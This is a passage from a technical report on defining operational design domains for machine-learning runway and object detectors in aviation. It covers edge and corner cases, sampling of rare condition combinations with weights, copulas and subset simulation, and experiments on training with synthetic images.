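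Their hypothetical system, which keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown, also shows why detecting unfamiliar images is not enough without a fallback. Each of three cameras feeds its own neural network through a filter that blocks unfamiliar images. A blocked image produces no steering data, and Paul and colleagues classify the loss of data from all three channels as catastrophic. They also require the flight management system to announce a failure when the channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. However, fog could affect all the cameras at once, so the networks might agree on a wrong position. If the filters block all three images instead, a pilot or another function has to steer.

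### One point, two categories: the take-off envelope

Kaakai and colleagues give an example in which a shortage of data narrows the model's ODD but not that of the constituent around it. The constituent supports take-off at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the local speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The developer has too little data on take-offs from airports below sea level, so the model is restricted to altitudes of 0 ft and above.

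| Speed and altitude | For the model | For the constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Feasible corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier |

In the third row, the model must never receive the take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft, but the constituent has to handle it correctly. Its pre-processing must therefore recognise the altitude and send the input to another function. A tester who excluded the point as an "outlier" would miss a case that the constituent's requirements cover. Kaakai and colleagues call the corner in the fourth row infeasible because no airport has a runway at 15,000 ft.

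Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed the Mach 0.4 speed limit during take-off, and in the example they reach Mach 0.5. If the developer meant to exclude them, the ODD should say so. Otherwise a requirement is missing and the limit has to rise to Mach 0.5. The point in the last row then becomes a feasible corner case for the constituent, and a take-off at Mach 0.4 and 5,000 ft changes from an edge case to a nominal one. The model also needs training data for the added speeds if it is to handle them. Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers from service because a cluster of legitimate operations beyond a limit suggests that the limit is wrong.

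The same envelope can also lack a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues describe an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft that receives a response suited to Mach 0.225, because the ODD ignores air temperature. Warmer air raises the speed of sound, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The gap is unrealistically large, since temperature alone could cause it only by rising about 78% on the absolute scale. The example still illustrates a novelty, because both speeds lie inside the limits.

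### Sorting conditions for a runway detector

The next example is a second runway detector, with a visibility limit of 3 km instead of the earlier 4 km. All the ranges are illustrative and no guide to a real design:

- distance to the start of the runway, from 0.5 to 5.5 km and never more than the visibility
- lateral angle, up to 4° either side of the centreline
- visibility, at least 3 km
- sun above the horizon, and at least 5° above it when within 30° of the camera's line of sight
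- runway surface dry or wet, without snow
- at least half of the paint left on the threshold markings
- dirt over no more than 2% of the image

| Condition | Reason | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Wet runway on an ordinary approach | Common in service, and the developer can film or simulate it | Nominal |
| Sun straight ahead, 5° above the horizon | Foreseeable, and at the glare limit | Edge case |
| Markings with half the paint left | Foreseeable, and hard to detect in flight if excluded | Edge case |
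| Visibility of exactly 3 km, aircraft 2 km out | At the visibility limit | Edge case |
| The same approach at a lateral angle of 4° | At two limits that can occur together | Feasible corner case |
| Visibility of 3 km, aircraft 5.5 km out | Haze hides the runway | Infeasible corner case |
| Visibility of 500 m | The function is not meant for it, and a weather report can reveal it | Outlier |
| Snow-covered runway | Foreseeable, but the developer has too few images; airport reports can warn of it | Outlier |
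| Dirt over 10% of the image | Foreseeable, but it may hide the runway; spots that stay still as the scene moves give it away | Outlier |
| 2.5 nautical miles stored as 2.5 km, in visibility of 4 km | The true distance is 4.6 km, beyond the visibility | Inlier |

Worn runway markings are the hardest condition to include in or exclude from the domain. Intact paint also looks faint from far away, so the detector could not reliably tell an excluded runway from a valid one. The developer could instead approve the function only for runways with recent inspection records. The exclusion could then be enforced on the ground, but someone would have to keep the list of approved runways current.

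Several entries would change if the wording were slightly different. At 3 km visibility, an aircraft exactly 3 km out is at the limits of both distance and visibility, so that frame is a feasible corner case. If the ODD had no parameter for the runway surface, the snow-covered runway would be a novelty, as it was for the first camera. A smear over 1% of the lens stays inside the ODD, and the detector has to work despite it.

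The developer can apply the five questions to the misrecorded distance only after correcting it. The true position is an outlier here, but the frame would have been nominal if visibility had been 10 km.

### Learning the boundary from data

Experts may overlook a dependency, especially when many parameters interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to derive the boundary from recorded operations. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gives a new condition $x$ a score between 0 and 1, which falls as the two move apart:

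$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\alpha_i(x)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets how far the influence of recorded condition $i$ reaches, and $N$ is the number of recorded conditions. If two recorded conditions give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give scores near zero, the total is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The new condition is inside the ODD if this total reaches a threshold. The method uses held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If the developer supplies known outliers, the method narrows the influence of recorded conditions near them until every outlier scores below a ceiling.

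Christensen and colleagues tested the method on collision-avoidance data with a known ODD, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical constituent and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Over 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. However, although the method was set to wrongly exclude at most 10% of valid points, it placed only 59% of the valid vertical test points and 46% of the valid horizontal ones inside the ODD. The 10% limit applies to conditions that resemble the recordings, and the recordings contained no points from large parts of the ODD.

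The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. In a test with a deliberately excluded region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given other points from the region as known outliers.

For edge cases, missing valid points is a serious weakness. The method gives isolated recordings a narrower influence than crowded ones, so a single valid frame with low sun and poor visibility extends the learned ODD very little. If the recordings contain no such frame, the method may exclude the condition. Christensen and colleagues warn that the boundary shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. They tested the method on numerical descriptions of encounters, not images.

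A learned boundary is more useful as a check on a written ODD. Legitimate flights that cluster beyond a written limit, like those of the cargo aircraft, are a reason to review that limit. Large empty areas inside the written ODD show where the developer needs more data. It is less clear whether a developer could submit the learned boundary as the ODD itself. Werner et al. found EASA's guidance ambiguous on this and assumed that an ODD has to come from requirements and functions.

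### A wide or a narrow domain

A narrow ODD makes the learning task easier and leaves fewer combinations of conditions to cover. Cappi and colleagues restricted theirs to one runway partly because an object detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should use. But there must be a way to detect each excluded condition and a fallback for when it occurs, and the aircraft will rely on both more often if the ODD is narrow.

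Paul and colleagues compared networks trained on images from one lighting condition with a network trained on all four, and their results are relevant to both sides. The table gives the error on test images, measured as the sum of the mean squared errors for lateral position and heading.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same condition as the test | 2.32 | 3.27 | 1.17 | 21.59 |
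| Afternoon only | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| All four conditions | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The afternoon network's error at night was about 21 times its error in the afternoon. The network trained on all conditions had a lower night error than the night specialist, but its night error was still at least four times its daytime errors. On overcast images, its error was more than twice that of the overcast specialist. It had about four times as much training data as each specialist, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. All the images came from one simulated runway and had only 8 × 16 pixels after processing, so the results are weak evidence of how a full-sized detector would perform.

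A rough calculation can help a developer decide whether to include a condition in the domain. Suppose the developer excludes rain, the monitor misses 5% of rainy approaches, and the model fails on 60% of those because it has never trained on rain. Then 3% of rainy approaches end in an undetected failure. Including rain reduces such failures only if the retrained model fails undetected on less than 3% of rainy approaches. Excluding rain also means handing over to the fallback on the other 95%, which carries risk and may be unacceptable at a rainy airport.

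A condition can belong in the domain of one layer but not another, as in the take-off example. A runway constituent could accept approaches by day and night while its model handles only daylight and another function handles darkness. This keeps the model's task small and the service available after sunset, but the developer has to build and certify the second function and test the switch between the two at dusk.

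## Generating rare combinations of conditions

Rare combinations seldom appear in recorded data because the frequencies of the individual conditions multiply. Suppose that 10% of the frames the second runway detector meets inside its ODD show a wet runway, 2% have a low sun ahead and 1% show worn markings. A "low sun ahead" is 5° to 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the camera's line of sight, and "worn" markings have 50% to 60% of their paint. These frequencies are illustrative. If the three conditions are independent, the share of frames with all of them is

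$$0.10 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.00002$$

or 2 in 100,000. The chance of finding at least one such frame in $n$ random draws is $1-(1-0.00002)^n$, which reaches 95% only at about 150,000 draws.

Rain usually comes with cloud that hides the sun. If only 2% of low-sun frames are wet, instead of 10%, the rate of the combination falls to 1 in 250,000, and it takes about 750,000 draws to have a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

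Video makes the problem worse because neighbouring frames are not independent samples. A camera that records ten frames a second for two minutes produces 1,200 frames of the same runway in the same sunlight. At that rate, 150,000 frames come from only 125 approaches. Even if the conditions are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of those approaches combines all three conditions is about 0.25%. Developers should therefore count approaches, not frames, when judging whether their records are likely to contain a rare combination.

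Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues note that collecting real data for vehicle perception takes a long time and depends on chance. In *Synthetic data generation for the continuous development and testing*, Schuster, Hagmanns and colleagues (2023) add that test drives cannot supply enough data on scenarios that are both extremely rare and extremely dangerous. They use a simulator to generate scenes for an autonomous excavator that has to detect barrels on a landfill site.

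### Low-probability sampling

In low-probability sampling, the developer first works out which valid conditions are rare, and then renders or collects images of them. This takes two probability distributions over the joint settings $x$ of the ODD parameters: $p(x)$ describes how often each setting occurs in operation, and $q(x)$ how often the developer chooses it. There are six steps:

1. Estimate $p(x)$ from operational data. For the runway detector, this means matching flight records with weather reports and inspections of the markings. Separate counts of wet runways and low suns are not enough, because they do not show how often the two coincide.
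2. Find the regions inside the ODD where $p(x)$ is low.
3. Choose a $q(x)$ that favours these regions, and draw settings from it. It must stay above zero wherever $p(x)$ is above zero, or the draws will never reach some valid conditions.
4. Discard settings that are impossible or outside the ODD.
5. Render the remaining settings in a simulator or collect real images of them.
6. Store the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ with each image.

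Suppose the developer independently draws a wet runway 50% of the time, a low sun ahead 30% of the time and worn markings 20% of the time. All three then coincide in 3% of draws, or 3,000 frames in 100,000 instead of 2. Each of these frames has a weight of 0.00002/0.03, or 1/1,500. The table assumes that the conditions are also independent in operation.

| Setting | Per 100,000 frames in operation | Per 100,000 draws from $q$ | Weight |
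|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no low sun ahead, markings intact | 87,318 | 28,000 | 3.12 |
| Wet, no low sun ahead, markings intact | 9,702 | 28,000 | 0.35 |
| Dry, low sun ahead, markings intact | 1,782 | 12,000 | 0.15 |
| Wet, low sun ahead, markings worn | 2 | 3,000 | 1/1,500 |

Multiplying the number of draws by the weight gives the number in operation, so the 3,000 frames in the last row count as two. A tester can use the weights to convert results on this deliberately unbalanced set into rates for ordinary flying.

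If only 2% of low-sun frames are wet, the correct weight in the last row is 1/7,500, but the images do not change. A developer who knows the ODD well but has poor operational records can therefore still generate rare combinations, though they should not rely on the weights.

Drawing from $q$ makes the set more complete but less representative, and the weights measure how far it has moved from operational frequencies. *DATED* (2023), a set of guidelines for synthetic engineering data, describes a similar trade-off. A model is often most accurate where its data are dense, so with a fixed number of images, wider coverage leaves fewer for the regions that matter most.

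#### Estimating the joint distribution

With three yes-or-no conditions, the developer can count how often each of the eight combinations occurs. Continuous parameters such as visibility and distance need some smoothing. A common choice is kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability on each of the $N$ recorded settings $x_i$ and averages them:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(x-x_i)$$

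The width $h$ of the hump $K_h$ determines how far each record's influence extends. A density also depends on the unit of measurement, so replacing distance with time to landing can change which regions look sparse. Comparing the probabilities of named regions, such as "wet, with the sun ahead at 5° to 10°", is safer because they stay the same in any unit.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic dependencies, which follow from physical laws or the motion of the system, from stochastic ones, which have to be estimated from data. The sun's position is deterministic because it follows from the date, time and place. At Lisbon's latitude, for example, an aircraft landing due north never has the sun within 30° of its nose. No such formula links rain and low sun, so the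 developer has to estimate that dependency from weather records.

#### Discarding the right settings

Discarding draws changes the distribution of those that remain. If the developer draws the aircraft's distance evenly from 0.5 to 5.5 km and visibility evenly from 3 to 20 km, distance exceeds visibility in just under 4% of draws. Discarding these makes each remaining setting slightly more likely than $q$ indicates, so the developer has to multiply every weight by about 0.96. The distribution $p$ should also cover only conditions inside the ODD.

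Impossible settings should not be confused with harmless or unlikely ones. In their collision-avoidance case study, Stefani and colleagues exclude encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to come into conflict in the time left. With 10 seconds left, for example, they exclude altitude differences above about 630 ft. Such encounters do occur, but we can calculate from the physics of the aircraft's motion that they are not dangerous. No comparable calculation can show that a runway image is harmless to a neural network.

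Stefani and colleagues also allow developers to filter out combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. This can make a test programme affordable, but a developer who applies the filter before searching for rare combinations may remove the ones the search is meant to find.

#### Real images and their weights

Real images can have reliable weights if the developer selects them from an archive by a known rule. If the developer keeps every frame with all three conditions and a random 1% of the ordinary ones, each ordinary frame needs 100 times the weight of a rare one. When a crew instead goes looking for a wet runway at dawn, nobody knows the selection rate. The images are still useful, but the developer should record that they have no reliable weight.

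### Uniform, stratified and combinatorial sampling

Several simpler methods need little or no knowledge of $p(x)$. The next table shows how many frames with all three conditions each method would produce, again assuming the conditions are independent.

| Method | Frames with all three conditions per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Random sampling at operational frequencies | 2 on average |
| Latin hypercube sampling at operational frequencies | 2 on average |
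| Low-probability sampling with the $q$ above | 3,000 on average |
| Uniform draws, with both values of each condition equally likely | 12,500 on average |
| Stratified sampling, with equal numbers from all eight combinations | Exactly 12,500 |
| Pairwise design with four settings and 25,000 frames of each | None or 25,000 |

Uniform draws do well here because each condition has only two values. Schuster and colleagues use them for the excavator, assuming a uniform distribution for each attribute and picking random values for each test case. Uniform draws work less well with continuous ranges. If the difficult part of the ODD is the lowest tenth of three ranges at once, they reach it on average once in 1,000 attempts, or once in a million with six ranges.

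Sampling the parameters evenly also does not guarantee an even spread of images. Cappi and colleagues spread the camera positions in LARD widely across the approach cone, but the runway's centre is still near the middle of most images. A detector trained on them will have few examples of runways near the edge of the frame.

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the ODD into cells and takes a fixed number of settings from each, so even improbable cells are sampled. The weights are simple to calculate if the probability of each cell is known. However, the number of cells grows quickly, and ten parameters with four bands each give more than a million. Schuster and colleagues describe a variant that needs fewer tests, equivalence partitioning, in which one value represents a class of values. This is risky near a limit. For example, a sun elevation of 7.5° may represent the band from 5°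 to 10° badly if glare gets much worse below 6°.

Combinatorial, or $t$-way, designs keep the number of settings small. The developer chooses a few values for each parameter, then builds a list of settings in which every combination of values of any $t$ parameters appears at least once. For the three conditions here, a pairwise design ($t=2$) needs only four settings:

- dry, no low sun ahead, markings intact
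- dry, low sun ahead, markings worn
- wet, no low sun ahead, markings worn
- wet, low sun ahead, markings intact

The list contains every pair of values but not the combination of wet runway, low sun and worn markings. If the developer swaps every value for its opposite, the list still covers every pair and includes the missing combination, so the table gives "none or 25,000" for this method. A developer who covers all pairs of ODD parameters, as EASA anticipates under LM-16, could end up with either list.

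A three-way design would include the combination but needs all eight settings. The savings grow with the number of parameters. For ten parameters with four values each, the theoretical minimum is 16 settings for a pairwise design and 64 for a three-way design, although real designs need somewhat more. The designs don't show how often each setting occurs. Some settings may also be impossible, and deleting one may remove valid pairs that appear nowhere else on the list.

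Latin hypercube sampling spreads draws evenly over each parameter separately. For 100 draws, the developer divides each parameter's range into 100 equally likely slices and uses each slice once, matching slices of different parameters at random. In the example, 100,000 draws would contain exactly 10,000 wet runways, 2,000 low suns and 1,000 sets of worn markings. Because the matching is random, all three still coincide in only two frames on average.

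In a 2023 report on learning assurance, EASA and Collins Aerospace suggested using Latin hypercube sampling to help fill the subspaces of an ODD. Stefani and colleagues note that the report demonstrates the check for filled subspaces only on combinations of mission patterns and operating environments, and that its evidence is a visual inspection of the distribution.

None of these methods uses the detector's results to decide what to sample next. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) criticizes random and grid search for this, and proposes two samplers that learn from earlier results. They balance exploring new scenes against searching near scenes that have proved risky. These samplers can find difficult cases sooner, but the resulting set reflects the weaknesses of one version of the model.

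### Vine copulas and subset simulation

Where conditions depend on each other and failures are very rare, a developer can combine a vine copula with subset simulation. A copula describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how often each value occurs. If $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of quantity $i$, the joint distribution is

$$F(x_1,\ldots,x_d) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\ldots,F_d(x_d)\big)$$

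where $C$ is the copula. A vine copula builds $C$ from $d(d-1)/2$ copulas of two variables each. These can have different shapes, so two quantities may be strongly linked when both are very high but hardly linked otherwise.

*Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies the combination to runway overruns. It uses a physical model of braking with twelve contributing factors, including headwind, landing mass, touchdown point and the delay before braking. With twelve factors, the vine has 66 two-variable copulas. The model calculates the stop margin, which is the length of runway left when the aircraft stops. A negative margin means an overrun.

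Subset simulation reaches such a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Höhndorf and colleagues first simulate 10,000 landings and keep the 1,000 with the smallest stop margins. They generate another 10,000 by varying these, accepting only landings at least as close to an overrun as the current threshold, and again keep the worst tenth. They repeat this until enough landings end in an overrun. If $A_1, \ldots, A_m$ are the increasingly severe events and $A_m$ is the overrun itself, then

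$$P(A_m) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_m \mid A_{m-1})$$

Generating an overrun with a probability of one in a million takes about six rounds, or 60,000 simulated landings. The same number of ordinary random draws would produce 0.06 overruns on average.

The algorithm works with independent variables, but the variables in real landings depend on one another. Höhndorf and colleagues therefore transform the variables of each selected landing into independent ones, vary those, restore the dependence with the vine copula and run the braking model on the result.

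For landings on a dry runway with one flap setting, Höhndorf and colleagues estimated an overrun probability of around one in a million. Their estimates were higher and varied more between runs when they used the vine copula than when they treated the factors as independent. They suggest that an unusual value of one factor often comes with an unusual value of another, which would make the higher estimates more realistic. But they do not know the true probability, so they could not tell whether the copula improved the estimate.

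To use the same method for the runway detector, a developer needs a score for each image that worsens as the detector approaches failure, such as the overlap between the predicted and true runway outlines. Each round requires rendering thousands of new images and running the detector on them. If rendering takes too long, the developer can fit a fast statistical approximation to the simulator's results, as in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024). The approximation may be wrong for combinations of conditions where it has few results.

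Subset simulation finds rare failures, so it can miss rare conditions that the detector handles well. If the detector copes with a wet runway, low sun and worn markings together, later rounds will probably not sample that combination, although a developer might still want it in the data for the next version. The search can also miss a separate group of failures if none of the early images comes close to it. The method of Höhndorf and colleagues needs continuous factors, so they analyse wet and dry runways separately. A developer would have to do the same for surface type or any other categorical factor.

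Höhndorf and colleagues applied vine copulas and subset simulation to ODDs in 2024. Stefani and colleagues report that this work removes implausible or unlikely combinations to concentrate on realistic regions. That is reasonable for estimating a failure probability, but a developer looking for rare combinations should keep the unlikely ones and remove only the impossible ones. Stefani and colleagues also note that a copula does not reduce the number of parameters, so a requirement to cover every combination of ranges is just as hard to meet.

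A Bayesian network is an alternative to the copula. The developer draws arrows from causes to effects, for example from cloud to rain and from rain to a wet runway. Experts can check these arrows more easily than 66 fitted copulas, but may leave an arrow out. Spencer (2020) used a Bayesian network to link the parameters of driving scenarios, then generated test cases by subset simulation.

### Sampling approaches from aircraft position broadcasts

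Most airliners regularly transmit their position through a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Tagebrand et al., 2021) used these broadcasts to estimate where aircraft fly as they approach Lisbon Airport.

They first filtered the records for January 2021. They kept positions within 9 nautical miles of the runway and below 10,000 ft, with a descent of at least 500 ft per minute, and removed aircraft that were not heading for that runway. A last filter removed unusual altitudes. They then chose positions for simulated images in three ways:

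- **Continuous normal.** They fitted smooth curves to the mean and spread of the aircraft's positions as functions of distance, chose distances evenly, and drew the lateral position and altitude from normal distributions.
- **Discrete normal.** They did the same with a separate mean and spread for each of eight bands, each 1 nautical mile long.
- **Perturbation.** They picked a recorded position at random and shifted it within a box measuring 40 m in each direction.

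For comparison, Lindén and colleagues also used recorded positions unchanged. With each method, they generated 8,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane, all at 2 p.m. under a clear sky with the aircraft level and aligned with the runway. They trained one detector on each set and tested all four on two test sets of 4,000 and 24,000 images, which used unmodified positions from later months.

The methods differed most in the unusual positions they produced. Perturbation gave the widest spread close to the runway and kept some positions of aircraft that had turned towards it late, which both normal methods missed. But it cannot fill a large gap in the records, because every new position is close to a recorded one. The discrete normal method gave the widest spread far from the runway. Part of that spread came from assuming symmetry. If aircraft joined the approach from one side, the method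 also created positions on the other side, where the records had none. ADS-B data cannot show whether those positions are unrealistic or just did not occur that month.

The effect on accuracy was small. Perturbation did slightly better on nearby runways and the discrete normal method on distant ones. Each did better at the distances where it had spread its positions most widely, which Lindén and colleagues take as a sign that variety helps. The evidence is limited because the test positions came from ordinary traffic at the same airport and would contain few rare approaches. A method could improve detection on those approaches considerably without changing average accuracy much.

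Lindén and colleagues then tested two of the detectors on conditions that had not varied in training. Changes in time of day, cloud, pitch, roll and yaw had modest effects. Changing the airport had a much larger effect, with accuracy falling sharply at Paris-Orly and to a fraction of its Lisbon level at Hamad International Airport in Qatar. They changed only one parameter at a time, so the study does not show how the detectors would perform under a combination such as heavy cloud and a large yaw angle.

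The study is most useful to developers for estimating part of $p(x)$. ADS-B provides realistic positions cheaply, and Lindén and colleagues suggest applying the distribution of these positions to airports with fewer records. But ADS-B data has no information about wet runways or worn markings. Developers have to match each approach with weather and inspection data from the same time, because sampling the weather separately would treat it as independent of where and when aircraft fly.

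### How the sampling can go wrong

Wrongly assuming independence can distort the estimates in either direction. It makes the combination in the runway example look five times as common as it is, and it probably made accidents in the overrun study look too rare. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) gives a more extreme example from structural engineering. The estimated failure probability of a simulated dome under several loads fell by a factor of about ten when a Gaussian copula replaced the independence assumption, and by another factor of about ten with a vine copula.

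A Gaussian copula represents ordinary correlation but treats sufficiently extreme values as almost independent. It can therefore underestimate how often rare combinations occur, because extremes may occur together much more often than moderate values suggest. Alnasser and Czado (2022), in *An Application of D-vine Regression for the Identification of Risky Flights*, chose a vine-based method for runway overruns partly because it can represent dependence between extremes. For the runway detector, a developer could test the assumption of near-independence by comparing how often low visibility occurs in all frames with how often it occurs in frames where the sun is close to its limit.

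Even a flexible copula cannot make up for missing records. Suppose an archive contains 10,000 independent approaches, none of which combines a wet runway, low sun and worn markings. If the true rate is 2 in 100,000, an archive of this size will probably contain no such approach, but the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 30 in 100,000. Kernel density estimation will still produce an estimate for this region, but it depends heavily on the chosen kernel width. The developer should therefore store a range for the weight, or at least mark it as uncertain. Only operational records contain information about $p$, so drawing more images from $q$ will not narrow the range.

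A simulator can generate an impossible scene even when every parameter has a valid value. Lindén and colleagues planned to include rain but dropped it because the simulator did not render the textures correctly. Had they kept the images, rain would have been recorded for images that did not show it properly. A simulator might also darken a wet runway without adding the reflection of a low sun. Such a frame is an inlier, so the developer has to compare a sample of the rendered images with real ones, starting with the combinations that $q$ weights most heavily.

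The sampling also cannot cover rare factors that have no parameter. If the ODD has no parameter for fresh tar on the runway, neither a $t$-way design nor a vine copula will include it, and a simulator will not produce it unless someone has built it into the scenery. Real images can contain it, so developers should search their archives for unusual frames as well as for rare parameter values.

The large effect of the airport in the ADS-B study suggests another partial remedy, which is to sample from more airports. "Airport" is a single parameter, but it stands for many unlisted properties, including the surface, the surrounding buildings and the colour of the ground. Adding airports brings in new combinations of these properties without anyone having to name them. However, the developer cannot calculate how often these combinations occur, so a weight based on the named parameters will not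 reflect how rare such a frame is.

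## Training on edge cases

To train a model on edge cases, a developer has to decide where to get images of them and what share of the training set those images should make up. A larger share gives the model more chance to learn the rare conditions, but it also makes the set less representative of the conditions the aircraft usually encounters, which can worsen the model's performance on ordinary approaches.

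### Where the images come from

| Method | What it can reproduce | What it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Real collection | Every effect the camera records, including effects nobody has listed | Conditions too dangerous or too rare to fly |
| Augmentation of real images | Changes of scale, brightness, blur and noise | Places, objects and light that the original image lacks |
| Pasting objects into images | New pairings of object and background | Shadows, reflections and plausible positions, unless someone adds them |
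| Simulation | Any condition the simulator can set, with exact labels | Effects the simulator leaves out, and the exact look of a real camera image |
| Oversampling or loss weights | More influence for images already in the set | Anything new |

One way to collect real edge cases is to search old recordings. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) describes searching driving data using outlier detection and a model that links images to text. It reports substantial gains on rare objects with only 20% of the training data.

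Augmentation works well for conditions that arise in the camera. For example, a developer can overlay a smear on any runway image, because a smear on the lens lies in front of the whole scene.

Pasting works best for separate objects. In *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025), placing extra vehicles in plausible positions helped most with rare classes such as trailers, which made up 0.6% of the training objects. It hardly changed results on small objects, so it may not help much with distant runways. Generated video can also supply rare examples. *M4World* (2026) adapts a video generator with a few clips of a truck hauling trees, and the synthetic clips helped a detector find such trucks without much effect on its ordinary results. This test covered only one kind of object, so it provides little evidence about weather or light.

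Real images are still the best choice where a developer can get them. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, converted real clear-weather driving images into fog, rain, snow and night scenes, using a network trained mainly on matching pairs of simulated images. They then tested a model that labels every pixel of a real image. The scores below are percentages, calculated by dividing the area where predicted and true regions overlap by their combined area, then averaging over the classes.

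| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clear-weather images | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| The same plus simple augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| The same plus augmented and synthetic images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real images from all conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

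Real images gave the best results in all four adverse conditions. The elaborate synthetic set did no better than simple augmentation at night or in rain, and its overall advantage came mostly from clear weather. Developers should therefore try augmentation before building a more complex pipeline. Raw simulator images did worse still. In a separate object-detection test, they scored 29.9, against 32.5 for augmentation.

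### Filling a gap in altitude

In *Filling the Gaps*, Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthetic images can fill a gap in the ODD. Their model detects people on the ground from a drone, for example to check that an emergency landing site is clear. The ODD covers altitudes from 4 to 103 m, but they used real training images only from below 70 m and kept 588 real images from above 70 m for testing.

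They filled the gap with the three classes of synthetic data that EASA describes:

- **Class 1, transformed real images.** They shrank the low-altitude images until people looked as small as they do from above 70 m, and joined up to four pieces into one image.
- **Class 2, recombined real images.** They cut 52 people out of aerial photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds.
- **Class 3, rendered images.** They placed virtual people in a game engine and photographed them from 70 to 103 m.

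The table gives average precision (AP), which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of the total area they cover. The ranges come from adding 0.1 to 1.5 synthetic images per real one, and each score is the average of three training runs.

| Training images | Above 70 m | Below 70 m |
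|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Real plus Class 1 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Real plus Class 2 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Real plus Class 3 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.53–0.57 |

Only Class 1 clearly improved results above 70 m, and it did not harm results below 70 m. Even the best score, 0.44, was well below the 0.56 that real training images gave at lower altitudes.

Class 1 had an advantage here, because all the real images show similar grassy areas and differ mainly in the size of the people. When Rüter and colleagues trained on synthetic images alone and tested on 60 images from another collection, Heridal, the ranking changed, with Class 2 scoring 0.30, Class 3 0.26 and Class 1 0.15. However, some Class 2 backgrounds also came from Heridal, which may have raised its score. It is safest to conclude only that shrinking real images works for a gap in altitude or distance. It would not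 help with a gap in weather, because rescaling an image of a dry runway does not make the runway look wet.

### Runways at night

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) studied a gap in training data that rescaling cannot fill. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports, and used the flight simulator X-Plane to generate 10,000 images of 199 airports. In a second version of the synthetic set, half of the 10,000 images showed night scenes. They tested on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight airports that appeared in none of the training sets.

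They compared five ways of using the data, three of which combine real and synthetic images: random mixing, equal numbers of each at every training step, and a method called CARE. CARE also uses equal numbers, but adds a loss term that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways in similar ways. The AP here is averaged over several overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it is not comparable with the drone results.

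| Training images | Day, synthetic set all day | Day, synthetic set half night | Night, synthetic set half night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Random mix | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Equal numbers | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| CARE | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The night detection score rose from 15 to about 43, although no model was trained on real night images. The study does not show how much of this gain came from the synthetic night scenes, because it gives no night score for models trained on synthetic daytime images. Some of the gain could come from training on 199 airports instead of 19. The differences between the mixing methods are small, and the paper gives only one score for each method.

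Chigot and colleagues labelled the real images automatically from GPS positions, so a label could be wrong if the camera was out of alignment or cloud hid the runway. Such errors matter most in poor visibility, where a developer may have very few images.

### LARD 2.0: up to the limits and just beyond

The runway data set *LARD 2.0* provides the most direct evidence on training near the boundary of an ODD. Its limits for a valid approach are:

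- distance to the start of the runway, from 280 to 6,000 m
- lateral angle, up to 3° either side of the centreline
- descent angle, from 1.8° to 5.2°, measured from a point 305 m beyond the start of the runway
- pitch, from −15° to 5°
- yaw, up to 24° either way, falling to 18.5° in the last 2,500 m
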